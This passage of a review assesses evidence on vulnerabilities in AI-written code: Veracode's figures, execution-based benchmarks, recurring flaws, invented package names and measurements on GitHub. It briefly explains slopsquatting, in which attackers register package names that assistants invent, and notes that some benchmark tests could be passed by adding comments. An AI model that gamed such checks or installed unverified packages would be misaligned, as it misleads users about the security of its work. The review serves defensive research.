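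Veracode's 2025 report went further and called it unlikely that language models would ever trace data this way directly. Mozilla used an AI model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, which makes that prediction doubtful. A model may be able to trace data when asked to look for flaws but still not do so when asked for a new feature.

### How far the series can be trusted

Veracode sells scanners and tools for fixing flaws and recommends them in its reports, so it profits from worry about AI-written code. Its October announcement was good news about AI models, which adds slightly to its credibility, but some of the figures are inconsistent with each other.

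If each flaw type has the same number of tasks, the four pass rates should average out to the headline figure. Their average is lower in every edition, and by 12 points in October. Vonk noticed the October mismatch but could not explain it. In the July 2026 results from Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the worst of the 11 models tested scored 50%, but the four flaw-type rates average 49%. An average can't be lower than every score that goes into it, so the flaw-type rates must cover a different set of models or weight the tasks differently. Perhaps they include older models from earlier editions, which would also explain why they hardly change.

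If so, the October table understates what current models can do. Cross-site scripting and log injection make up half of the 80 tasks. Even if all 18 models tested in October had passed every other task, they would have needed to pass 24% of the tasks for these two flaws to average 62% overall, but the published rates for the two flaws average only 15%. Individual results also suggest that the table is too low for current models. Veracode's *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that this OpenAI model passed 60% of the cross-site scripting tasks in August 2026, although it was still markedly weak on log injection.

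The set of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so some of the six-point rise in the headline figure could come from the addition of stronger models. Comparing models from the same company avoids this problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% in October 2025, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 73% a year later, a gain of about 19 tasks. OpenAI's best score rose only from 72% to 73% over the same period, so the year's progress at these two companies was mostly Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

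Veracode's new record of 73% beats the previous one by about one percentage point. Veracode compared it with a previous high of 68%, but that was only the best score in its July 2026 edition. In November 2025, Veracode (2025) had announced 72% for GPT-5 Mini as "the highest recorded to date". With 80 tasks, each worth 1.25 percentage points, the difference is about one task. The breakdowns use even fewer tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's 15-point improvement in Python over its predecessor, which Veracode highlighted, amounts to three tasks out of 20.

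### Scanning code and running it

Scanner-based scores depend on the scanner's accuracy. Veracode says it chose flaw types that its tool detects very accurately, but tests of other scanners have found large errors in both directions. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite an early study of Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the targeted flaw in 18% of samples, while people checking by hand found it in 74%.

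Cankurt found the opposite problem, too many false alarms. Five free scanners produced 1,173 distinct warnings about the 534 answers, and only 175 of them (15%) were confirmed on inspection. For 78% of the confirmed flaws, only one scanner had raised a warning, and which one varied, so a study using any single scanner would have missed many of them. Kordonsky and colleagues confirmed a far higher share of their scanner warnings, 74% to 82%. Part of the difference is probably that Cankurt counted a flaw only if an attacker could exploit it in a realistic setting and treated borderline cases as false alarms.

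A scanner also can't determine whether the code does its job. A function that should query a database but never does can't have a SQL injection flaw, so it passes. Veracode checked a small sample by hand and found such cases extremely rare, but it did not test whether the code worked.

Newer benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks, run the code to check both whether it works and whether it is secure. CWEval, for example, has 119 short tasks in five languages. One set of tests checks that the function works, and another feeds it an input designed to trigger the flaw. Santos de Moura and colleagues used CWEval to test 32 models from seven companies, mostly three successive generations from each. They collected 100 answers per task from each model, for a total of 380,800 programs.

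They found that in every company's line of models, the newest generation wrote working, secure code more often than the oldest. This contradicts an earlier study of three model families, which concluded that models were getting "smarter, but not safer". Among the newest flagship models, the share of answers that worked but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's share had fallen from about 30% two generations earlier. Google's barely fell, even though its proportion of working and secure answers rose from about 38% to 66%, because many more of its answers now worked.

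Log injection stayed close to its maximum in nearly every model, so Veracode's scanner alone doesn't explain its low scores for that flaw. Cross-site scripting varied greatly between models. It disappeared from the answers of OpenAI's newest flagship but stayed near its maximum in Alibaba's Qwen models. Some flaws returned after an upgrade. Gemini 2.5 Pro's code almost never had integer overflows, in which a calculation exceeds the largest number the allotted memory can hold, but Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest rate of this error among the newest models.

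Other benchmarks set larger tasks. BaxBench asks for the server side of a web application. It has 392 tasks, covering 28 applications in each of 14 programming frameworks, according to *MACGen* (2026). Its tests first check that the program works and then attack it. Santos de Moura and colleagues report that the attacks succeeded against about half of the working programs. SusVibes places an agent inside an existing project. Its creators built each task around a change in which developers had fixed a vulnerability, and included tests for function and security. It has 186 tasks, all in Python, with answers averaging 175 lines, according to *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026).

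Wu and colleagues, most of them at Alibaba or the National University of Singapore, built a harder successor from 150 real vulnerabilities. For each one, they removed the vulnerable code from its project and asked an agent to rewrite it from a description that didn't mention security. They removed either a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, which gave three tasks per vulnerability and 450 in all. Hidden tests then checked whether the program worked and tried a known attack on it. Some of the ready-made tests the researchers started with inspected the text of the code, so an agent could pass by adding the right comments. The researchers therefore rewrote all the tests to check how the program behaved.

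Six leading agents produced working code in 74% to 91% of tasks, but code that was both working and secure in 16% to 25%. Claude Fable 5 did best. The secure scores count broken code as a failure, so not all of the remaining code was vulnerable. Of all GPT-5.6 Sol's answers, 89.1% worked and 24.7% were both working and secure, so about 72% of its working answers were insecure.

The researchers then reran four of the agents with one extra sentence asking for code that was also secure.

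| Model | Working | Working and secure | Working and secure, with the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

For three of the four models, the reminder made the code much more secure and almost no less likely to work. These models can evidently write more secure code than they do by default. Yet most answers still failed, and success rates varied widely by the kind of flaw. Before the reminder, the agents succeeded in 34% of tasks where the danger was a memory error, which careful programmers routinely guard against, but in under 1% of tasks where the program had to withhold information from unauthorized people. Those tasks depended on a policy that the description did not state, and the reminder barely helped with them.

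Wu and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases, so the low scores don't measure how often agents write flaws in ordinary work. They ranked most of the candidate vulnerabilities by the size of the project and of the fix, then picked the hardest in each language. Memorization may also have lowered the scores, since Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reproduced the original project's code from their training data, including the flaw. GPT-5.6 Sol did better when it rebuilt a large part of the project than when it filled in a single function. The researchers suggest that the code around a small gap makes an agent more likely to recreate the original mistake.

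### Why the rates differ so much

GPT-5.6 Sol was evaluated on all three main tests, and its results varied widely depending on the test. It failed 30% of Veracode's tasks. On CWEval, 13% of its answers worked but were insecure, compared with 64% on Wu and colleagues' benchmark. Studies of older models vary about as widely. Santos de Moura and colleagues cite one that found flaws in at least 62% of 331,000 C programs and another that found exploitable flaws in at least 11% of 2,500 PHP websites.

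Longer programs give a model more chances to make a mistake. If each page of a website had an independent 5% chance of a flaw, a 20-page site would have a 64% chance of at least one. A study that reports the share of flawed programs will therefore find a higher rate than one that reports the share of flawed functions, even if the model is equally likely to make a mistake in any given function. The rate also depends on how many types of flaw a study checks for. Veracode looks for one particular flaw in each task, whereas Cankurt counted any flaw that five scanners could find.

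The same flaw can be much more common in one programming language than in another. One group of CWEval tasks asks for a program that checks the digital signature on a token, a small file that proves who a user is. Santos de Moura and colleagues found that 73% of the working programs in Go were insecure, compared with 4% in Python. The popular Python library will not read a token unless the programmer names the signature method to accept, so almost every model named one. In the other languages they examined, the models tended to write programs that accepted several methods. The low rate in Python therefore reflects the library's design much more than the models' knowledge of security.

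Results also depend on the prompt's wording, as the one-sentence reminder shows, and on how the test treats broken code. Wu and colleagues count broken code as a failure, while Veracode leaves it out of its security score. A headline such as "AI code is 40% vulnerable" therefore reflects both the model and the test. Changes in results on a single test are more informative, provided the tasks and the checker stay the same.

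None of these rates can be multiplied by the amount of AI-written code to estimate how many vulnerabilities AI adds. Such an estimate would also require knowing how often ordinary programming offers a choice like the ones in the tests, how often users ask for security, and how many flaws developers catch before release. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* comes close to doing this multiplication when it argues that "the same failure rate now applies to much more code".

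### The missing human baseline

Veracode, Cankurt, Santos de Moura and colleagues, and Wu and colleagues tested only AI, so they have no human baseline, meaning results from people who did the same tasks under the same conditions. Without one, a pass rate of 62% is hard to interpret. Veracode's results would be an argument for using AI if professional programmers given the same 80 functions and no mention of security passed 50%, and an argument against it if they passed 80%. People might well do badly on the log injection tasks, since they would have no more information than the models about which values came from a visitor.

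The real projects behind Wu and colleagues' benchmark can't serve as a human baseline, because every task comes from code that turned out to be vulnerable. The original developers would score zero, but that doesn't mean AI agents, which scored 16% to 25%, write more secure code than people. If someone collected 150 flaws that AI had introduced and asked people to write the same code, the people would look better for the same reason.

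Perry and colleagues did compare people with and without an assistant, which is closer to what a company needs to know when deciding whether to adopt one. But their study was small, and the assistant they tested was far weaker than today's. Newer assistants might close the gap between the two groups by writing safer code, or widen it if people trust them more and check less. Repeating the study with current agents and experienced programmers would help settle this, especially if participants did not know the researchers were interested in security.

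Until someone runs such a comparison, these tests can't establish whether replacing a human programmer with an AI one adds or removes vulnerabilities. Evidence that models have improved but still fail doesn't show whether they write more or less secure code than people do.

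## Experiments on whether the same flaws recur across programs

Researchers compare many programs from the same model to measure recurrence, or how regularly the model repeats a flaw when it builds the same kind of feature again. They do this because a failure rate doesn't show whether a model makes the same few mistakes in every program or different ones each time.

### Predicting hidden flaws from visible features

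Kordonsky and colleagues at the Technion asked whether an outsider could guess a web application's hidden flaws from its visible behavior. This should be possible if a model tends to build the same feature with the same flaw. The June 2026 version of their study covers 1,050 programs written by GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Composer and Grok. Its figures differ from those in the February abstract.

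Most of these programs (900) were online shops, internal company tools, social networks, blogs or dashboards. For each type, every model received five requests, each worded five ways, which produced 25 applications. Each model then built five more applications per type from new requests, and the researchers set these aside for testing. They used the first group to profile each model, recording which flaws tended to accompany which visible features, and then used the profile to predict flaws in the test applications.

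A prediction counted as a hit if a scanner found at least one of the predicted flaw types in the code. With the scanner CodeQL, the hit rate was 69.4%, compared with 10.1% for random guesses that named the same number of flaw types. With Semgrep, it was 72.5%, compared with 20.3%. The predictions averaged about five flaw types per application for CodeQL and eight for Semgrep, so the hit rates were not a result of listing every possible flaw type.

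A hit still requires only one correct prediction out of several. It shows that a scanner raised a matching warning, but not that anyone could break in. Gemini 3 Pro's profile was the most precise, but only 54.4% of its predictions matched a finding, and GPT-5.2's came second with 36.2%. The researchers' manual check also found that some scanner warnings were false alarms. Because a match concerns the type of flaw, two applications can match without sharing any faulty lines of code.

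The hit rates also seem to leave out some of the 150 test applications. The published confidence intervals fit samples of 98 applications for CodeQL and 120 for Semgrep. The missing ones are probably those in which the scanner found nothing, so no prediction could have been right. If all 150 counted, the hit rates would be about 45% for CodeQL and 58% for Semgrep. The rates for random guesses would fall in the same proportion, so the predictions would still beat chance by the same ratio. The lower hit rates matter because an outsider would not know in advance which applications had flaws to find.

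Random guessing is also a weak baseline, because someone who always named the most common flaws in AI-written code would beat it without knowing anything about the model. To check whether a few common warnings explained the result, Kordonsky and colleagues removed the three most frequent types from both the predictions and the scanner findings. The hit rate with Semgrep was then 63.6%, compared with 18.3% for random guesses, so the profiles had evidently captured more than the most common flaws.

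The profiles also worked on types of application they had not been built from. The researchers left one type out when compiling a profile, then tested the profile on that type. Averaged over the five types, the hit rate was 85.67% for Claude 4.5 Opus with Semgrep, compared with 88% when the profile included the type. The lowest average was 57.11%, for Gemini 3 Flash with CodeQL. Leaving a type out lowered the hit rate by no more than about six percentage points for any of the six models with either scanner, so a model's mistakes in blogs and shops help predict its mistakes in dashboards.

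Some individual results are based on small samples. All six models had a hit rate of 100% on online shops, but each model had built only five shops for testing. Results for the 150 remaining programs, from a second benchmark, ranged from 0% to 100% between small groups. Those programs had an average of 2.5 visible features, compared with 8.6 in the main set, so there was less to base a prediction on.

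The study does not fully reproduce an actual attack. An outside attacker would have to know which model wrote the application. The researchers cite evidence that models leave recognisable traces in their output, but they did not test whether anyone could identify the model behind a website. In the large-scale test, software read the list of features from the source code, which an outside attacker would not have, although the researchers checked by hand that the same features were visible from outside. All the test programs were web applications that one model had written alone. Many real products combine code from several models and people, which should make their flaws harder to predict.

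### How many flaws come back

Kordonsky and colleagues also measured recurrence directly. They recorded each combination of a visible feature and a type of flaw in the code behind it, then counted how many combinations appeared more than once.

| Model | Under more than one wording of a request | In more than one application of the same type | In another type of application too |
|---|---|---|---|
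| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 34% | 42% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 21% | 32% | 54% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 25% | 41% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30% | 36% | 53% |
| Composer | 36% | 46% | 57% |
| Grok | 12% | 28% | 57% |

The wording scores are surprisingly low given the successful predictions. When a model built the same application from five versions of a request, most of the combinations (88% for Grok) appeared in only one of the five. But the scores give a one-off mistake as much weight as one that a model makes every time. A model could make a few mistakes consistently and many others occasionally, and the consistent ones alone would be enough for a prediction to succeed.

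For every model, combinations were more likely to recur in other types of application than within the same type, by an average of about 17 percentage points. The researchers take this as a sign that many of the flaws come from how a model generally writes code rather than from the kind of application it is building.

However, the comparison is uneven, because the score for other types counts a match in any of four types, while the score for the same type counts matches in only one. Suppose a model makes a certain mistake in 2% of its applications, whatever their type, and builds 30 of each type. If the mistake appears at all within a type, the chance it appears there more than once is about 27%. The chance it appears at least once among the 120 applications of the other types is 91%. A large gap would arise even if habits carried over no better between types than within them. The test on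 unfamiliar types is better evidence of general habits, because it measures how well a profile predicts flaws in new applications.

### One model's habits or everyone's

If flaws recur because of the model, an attacker who learns which flaws one model tends to produce gains an advantage only against that model's programs. If they recur because of the task, they should appear whichever model writes the program, and perhaps even when a person writes it.

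To test whether each model has its own pattern of flaws, Kordonsky and colleagues predicted each application's flaws from the profile of a different model. With Semgrep, coverage (the share of an application's scanner findings that the profile predicted) fell by 16.4 percentage points. The hit rate fell by 25.7 points for Grok and by about 14 for Composer and Claude 4.5 Opus. These drops were several times larger than the variation between repeated trials, so the patterns do differ between models.

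But another model's profile still worked fairly well. The researchers describe the 16.4-point loss as a reduction by a factor of 1.36, which implies that coverage fell from about 62% to 46%. Another model's profile therefore predicted about three quarters as much as the model's own. Most of the pattern seems to be common to the six models, with a smaller part specific to each.

Nobody has tested whether a profile compiled from human-written websites would also cover about 46% of the flaws in AI-written applications. If it did, the shared part of the pattern would come from how people build websites in general, and models would have inherited it. If it covered far less, AI-written code would have a recognisable set of flaws of its own.

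A much smaller study suggests that the task matters even more. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Kahn and Hastings (2026) asked ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini for three scripts an office worker might want: one to collect product prices from web pages, one to email a list of recipients, and one to sort files into folders. Each tool wrote each script once. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, then reviewed the nine scripts and grouped its findings into 17 classes. Nine classes appeared in code from all three tools, and only three appeared in code from a single tool.

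The shared flaws were often obviously related to the script's job. All three price-collecting scripts would fetch any address they received, including one inside the company's network. All three email scripts inserted text from a spreadsheet into messages without making it safe first. Kahn and Hastings concluded that the risk depends on the task, and that companies should worry less about which tool to trust than about whether to use such scripts without review.

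Their evidence is too thin to rule out differences between models. They asked the AI reviewer for no more than five findings per script, and it returned exactly five every time, for a total of 45. Each tool therefore had 15 findings, however secure its scripts were, before the researchers had Claude Code merge the duplicates, so the similar totals for the three tools, between 12 and 14 classes each, are much less informative. Using a single reviewer could also have inflated the overlap, because it may tend to report the same problems everywhere. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and some, such as code that never runs, are closer to poor maintenance than to vulnerabilities. The three tools may not be fully independent either, since Microsoft has relied heavily on OpenAI's models for Copilot.

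In a larger experiment, *Cross-Cutting Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Code*, Peng, Wang and Zhu (2026) gave five openly available models 148 programming requests five times each, producing 3,700 short programs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether each program had any of nine types of flaw, and found at least one in 68.8% of the programs. The rate varied only from 65.1% to 73.8% between models. All five models had the same outcome on 65.5% of the requests. On all but three of those requests, every model wrote flawed code at least once. On the other three, every model wrote secure code every time.

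Peng and colleagues infer that the request matters more than the model, but the 65.5% agreement partly reflects how often the models failed. Each model wrote flawed code at least once in five tries for at least 80% of the requests. At such rates, all five would have the same outcome for 40% to 50% of the requests even if their failures were unrelated. The actual agreement is higher, so some requests seem to cause trouble for every model, but the effect is smaller than the 65.5% figure suggests. The figure also doesn't show that the models wrote the same flaws, since two models count as agreeing if one leaves a password in the code and the other fails to check a file name.

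The models in this study were also small, with 4.5 billion to 30 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Stronger models may differ more, as they did on cross-site scripting in Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests. A flaw that all models share today could later appear in only a few, if some developers fix it and others don't.

### Flaws that occur together

Peng and colleagues also looked at which flaws appear in the same program. The most common pair, found in 226 of the 3,700 programs, was a hard-coded credential (such as a password written directly into the code) and a missing check on whether a user has permission to do something. Of the programs with weak cryptography, 57% also had a hard-coded credential, compared with 26% of all programs with any flaw.

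These three flaws formed one cluster, most common when the request involved logins or databases. The other cluster combined careless handling of file names and system commands with memory errors, and was associated with requests about reading and writing files. About a third of the requests triggered flaws from both clusters.

The researchers suggest that models lack a "holistic model of security". The models usually avoided SQL injection, which appeared in only 11.5% of the programs where it was possible, but they often left credentials in the code. This fits Veracode's finding that models handle SQL injection well and some other flaws badly. Models seem to learn individual safe habits without learning a general tendency to write secure code.

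The link between weak cryptography and hard-coded credentials is weaker evidence for this than it appears. The 26% baseline includes many programs that had no reason to handle credentials. Among the programs where the judge considered credentials relevant, 79% had one hard-coded. The two flaws may therefore occur together mainly because login code gives a programmer the chance to make both mistakes. A fair test would include only programs where both were possible and check whether one made the other more likely.

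Some of the most striking patterns also rest on few examples. When a program had both cross-site scripting and weak cryptography, it had a hard-coded credential 82.5% of the time, but only about 33 programs had all three. The study's claim that asking for secure code makes no difference has even less support, because almost none of the requests contained words such as "secure" or "validate". In Wu and colleagues' tests of newer models, a one-sentence reminder usually helped.

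Whatever their cause, clusters of flaws are useful to reviewers. Someone who finds a hard-coded password in AI-written login code has good reason to check the code's encryption and permissions next. For a given number of flaws, clustering within programs leaves fewer programs affected, though each has more flaws. Only flaws that repeat across programs produce the correlation that can put an unusually large number of applications at risk at once.

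### Invented package names

In most of these studies, "the same flaw" means the same type of flaw. Package hallucination, in which a coding assistant recommends a software package that does not exist, allows a much stricter test, because researchers can check whether two programs contain exactly the same invented name.

Programmers install packages by name from public registries, mainly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. If an AI assistant recommends a package that doesn't exist, trying to install it usually just causes an error. But almost anyone can publish on these registries, so an attacker could register the invented name and put malicious code there. The next person to follow the same recommendation would then install that code. Security researchers call this slopsquatting. It works only if assistants keep inventing the same names, since nobody else would try to install a package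 whose name came up only once.

In the main early study, *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in Python and JavaScript. They then identified the packages each sample needed, mostly by asking the model that wrote it. Of the 2.23 million package names the models gave, 19.7% were for packages that did not exist. These included 205,474 distinct names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for openly available ones.

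To test for repetition, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and gave each one to the same model ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases, some of the time in 18%, and never in 39%. So most invented names either recur consistently or don't recur at all, much as the Technion results suggest for flaws in web applications. Making the models' word choices less random did not eliminate invented names, because for some requests the invented name was the model's most likely answer.

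Most of these habits seemed to belong to individual models, since 81% of the different names were each produced by only one model. But this count can mislead, because it gives a name that appeared once as much weight as one that appeared hundreds of times.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same requests to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The share of package names that did not exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. That is about the same as for the commercial models of 2024, even though models had become much better at programming since then. DeepSeek's openly available model, at 4.8%, was within the range of the commercial ones.

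Of the 2,282 different names the models invented, 104 (less than 5%) were invented by all five models. Those 104 accounted for 2,699 of the 6,363 times a model gave an invented name, or 42%. Rare names mostly came from a single model, while frequent ones tended to be shared by all five. An attacker would gain most from the frequent names, and switching to another company's model would not protect against them.

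Churilov suggests that the models learned the shared names from the same public tutorials and discussions, which often refer to a package by an informal name. Of the 104 names, 54 differ from a real package's name by a single character. People also mistype and misremember package names, and attackers exploited this long before AI wrote code. Neither study tested programmers' memory of package names, so it is unclear whether AI has made such mistakes more common or only more uniform.

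Even checking whether a package exists can produce errors. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper reported rates about a quarter higher and 127 shared names. They relied on outdated package lists and counted some correct code as using invented packages, because in Python the name used to import a package can differ from the name used to install it. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* found a similar problem.

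That 2026 paper tested eight models, some of them very small, and found an average rate of 24.7% for Python. Without a correction for Python's built-in modules, the rate would have been 32.3%. The high rate shows that the problem is still severe outside the leading models. Letting the models look up relevant packages first reduced the rate to 11.5%.

Models can also catch many of these mistakes themselves. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular packages were real, three answered correctly more than 75% of the time. An assistant that checked each name against the registry before using it would catch more invented names, but it would miss any that an attacker had already registered.

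### How often attackers use the invented names

In the first well-known demonstration, which was harmless, the security researcher Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 programming questions and published an empty package under a made-up name that they repeatedly generated. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that it was downloaded 30,000 times in three months. Some of these downloads may have come from people following a copied instruction rather than from models generating the name again. The security company Aikido reports that Alibaba had copied the faulty installation instruction into the documentation of one of its public projects.

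Copying played an even larger part in a case from January 2026. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido, noticed an invented JavaScript package name that blended the names of two real packages, and registered it before anyone else did. The name, which nobody had planted, spread to 237 public code repositories as people copied and adapted instruction files for AI agents, according to the developer site DZone, and agents tried to install it. One invented name can therefore reach many projects even if no model invents it again. Aikido sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in publicising them.

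Churilov's study gives a better idea of how often outsiders register invented names. Outsiders registered 25 of the 2,282 names (roughly 1%) within about six months. At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. Most of the others were published packages whose contents Churilov did not inspect, and some may belong to researchers or defenders who wanted to stop attackers from registering the names.

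Churilov's list of 104 shared names was also accidentally public from the end of April to early November 2026, which made it possible to test whether publicity attracts attackers. Only one of the names was registered in that time, and that package was empty. Names that had never been public were registered at about the same rate. The test was small, though, and could reliably have detected only a rise from 1% to about 10% or more.

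The models also suggested at least 23 package names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Because these packages once existed, the models may have learned their names from old web pages rather than invented them. The suggestions still show that a model can keep recommending a package after its removal.

Reports of larger-scale abuse are less conclusive. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that attackers published nearly 800 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours in August 2026. The article links the campaign to AI because the packages had plausible names like those that models invent. Plausible names also fool people, so this does not establish that the attackers took the names from models or that any assistant recommended them. *'HalluSquatting' Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* (Kovacs,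 2026) reports that researchers had shown a month earlier that attackers could exploit invented names to run code through popular AI assistants, but this was a demonstration, not a real attack.

A registry can block a dangerous invented name for everyone at once, whereas no central authority can correct repeated flaws in applications' own code. When Churilov sent the earlier list to PyPI's security team, the team reported that existing rules already prevented outsiders from registering all but 41 of the Python names. The security company Socket judged that outsiders could register 12 of the 18 JavaScript names. Blocking the names that are still available would protect users of every model, including those whose assistants keep inventing them.

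## Measurements of AI-written code in public repositories and live applications

Controlled tests can't show how much flawed AI-written code ends up in software that people use. To measure that, researchers have to identify the AI-written code in real projects. Most of it isn't labeled, so their results depend heavily on how they identify it.

### Finding AI-written code

Programmers save their work in commits, each of which records a set of changes, an author's name and a short message. On GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, they also propose changes through pull requests, which others can review before accepting. Many coding agents leave a signature in these records, such as a line naming Claude as co-author. A signature is good evidence that an agent took part, but its absence proves little. *Agent or Human?* by Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) reports that Claude Code lets users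 replace the line with any text and that the coding tool Cursor lets them switch it off. The paper also describes a pull request that added 8,770 lines to a media player without any signature. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, the contributor said they had used AI only to complete lines, and there was not enough evidence in the records to tell who was right.

The number of signatures also depends on where researchers look. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories. They found 28,154 commits made under Claude Code's own account up to late 2025, which is the kind of evidence most such studies use. Searching commit messages as well raised the total to 850,157, about 30 times as many. OpenAI's agent Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests in another group's data, but Khosravani and Mockus found only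 843 commits with its signature. Projects often merge Codex's pull requests in a way that erases the signature from the commits.

Some researchers instead count projects that contain an instruction file for an agent. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) points out that such a file shows that a project is ready for an agent, but not who wrote the vulnerable lines.

Software that recognises AI-written code from its content would avoid all these gaps, but Horikawa and colleagues found that it works poorly. They took 2.7 million commits from long-established projects, removed the signatures, and tested whether detectors could distinguish commits by five agents from the rest. Agents had made 5.9% of the commits. Out of every 1,000 commits, the best detector would flag about 88, of which 29 would be by agents and 59 apparently by people. It would miss another 30 by agents. Some of the flagged commits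 attributed to people may be unsigned AI work, so the detector's true accuracy could be somewhat higher.

Most of the detector's success came from the commit messages. Claude Code's messages typically had 73 words, and people's had 10. When the researchers compared commits of similar size and used only the code, the detector ranked a Claude Code commit above a human one 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

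### How much new code AI writes

More than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September 2026 began with an agent's draft, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). That was about 110 million pull requests, roughly six times as many as in March.

Counts of AI-marked commits give much lower shares. In projects with at least one such commit, Khosravani and Mockus found that AI-marked commits rose from 1.6% of activity in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026. Horikawa and colleagues' 5.9% covers June 2025 to August 2026. Claude Code alone accounted for over 4% of public commits on GitHub in early 2026, Georgia Tech's Hanqing Zhao said in Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Sound the Alarm on Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*. Antipov (2026), in *Доля коммитов с участием нейросетей на GitHub выросла в десять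 раз*, reported that the share of AI-marked commits rose tenfold in a year.

Timing and missing signatures account for some of the difference between 40% and 6%. The two figures also count different things. An agent may draft a pull request that a person then rewrites or rejects, and a commit can contain one line or thousands. According to *Agentic Much?* (2026), agents' contributions are larger than people's, so their share of commits understates their share of lines. That study found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) estimated 15% to 19% for October 2025.

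Companies report higher figures for their own code. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026) cites reports that AI generates 75% of new code at Google and, as of 2025, up to 30% of the code at Microsoft. Outsiders can't check these figures, and companies may differ on whether autocomplete suggestions that a programmer accepts count as AI-written.

The best measurements suggest that AI agents now draft a large minority of proposed changes on GitHub. Nobody has measured what share of the lines of code in released software is AI-written.

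### The evidence from *AI Code in the Wild*

*AI Code in the Wild* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) is the most ambitious attempt to measure AI-written vulnerabilities without signatures. The researchers, from Peking University and the technology company Tencent, applied a detector to the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories from 2022 to mid-2025 and to more than 7,000 code changes linked to CVE entries. They claim that near-identical insecure templates recur across unrelated projects because the projects used the same AI model. If true, this would be the most direct evidence from real software that AI produces correlated vulnerabilities.

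The detector labelled 39% of documentation files as AI-written, along with 34% of files containing a program's core logic, 22% of tests and 10% of configuration and data files. The paper's abstract lists tests among the places where AI-written code concentrates and contrasts them with core logic, although the detector labelled a larger share of core logic files as AI-written.

Some types of flaw were unusually common in code labelled as AI-written. That code accounted for 50.7% of the flaws under CWE-1236 and 43.1% of those under CWE-916, compared with less than 25% of flaws overall. The official CWE list uses CWE-1236 for exported spreadsheet data that can run as a formula and CWE-916 for weak hashing of stored passwords, but the paper gives both different names. Flaws in the AI-labelled code were about as severe as the rest, with a median score of 7.0 out of 10 compared with 7.1. Attackers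 could reach 86.8% of them over a network, compared with 80.8% of the others.

All of these results depend on the detector, which combines five tools built to recognise AI-written prose. Wang and colleagues tested it on equal numbers of human-written and AI-written files. It identified 72% of the AI-written files, and 72% of the files it labelled as AI-written were labelled correctly. These figures imply that it mislabelled about 29% of the human-written files. At that rate, a project with no AI-written code would appear to be about 29% AI-written.

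This rate is about as high as many of the shares the study reports. The detector labelled around 33% of JavaScript files as AI-written, which would correspond to a true share of about 10%. It labelled 25% of Java files as AI-written, fewer than its false alarms alone should have produced. The AI share of vulnerabilities was also lower than false alarms alone should have produced. The detector must therefore have a different error rate on these projects than in the test, and that rate is unknown.

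One likely reason is that the human-written test files date from 2008 to 2010. Wang and colleagues chose those years to be certain that no language model had written the files. Programming has changed since then, and a detector may mistake modern human-written code for AI-written code. TypeScript had the highest share of AI-labelled files, at 45%, but it was not among the ten languages in the test set. Microsoft released it in 2012, so no human-written examples from 2008 to 2010 were available.

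The results for 2022 are even harder to believe, because the detector attributed 60% to 68% of that year's contributions to AI, although ChatGPT appeared only at the end of November and GitHub Copilot was in limited preview until June. The share was about 55% in 2023 and 2024 and 65% in 2025. A working detector should have shown a steep rise over those years, so this one seems to be responding largely to something other than AI.

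The claim about near-identical templates has even less support. It appears in the abstract, but the body of the paper doesn't report how many templates there were, how many projects were affected or how similar the code was. The closest result is that AI-labelled flaws are concentrated in certain CWE types, which doesn't show that any projects share code. To establish the claim, researchers would need to find the same insecure lines in many projects, show that AI wrote them, and rule out copying from a shared tutorial or library. The experiments on repeated requests make the claim plausible, but this study provides no usable evidence for it.

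### Files that programmers credit to AI

For *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code*, Schreiber and Tippe (2025) searched GitHub in February 2024 for comments such as "by ChatGPT" or "using GitHub Copilot". Most of the 82,413 results were duplicates, documents or data files. They narrowed the rest to 7,703 files in Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, and later removed 586 in which the search phrase was not in a comment.

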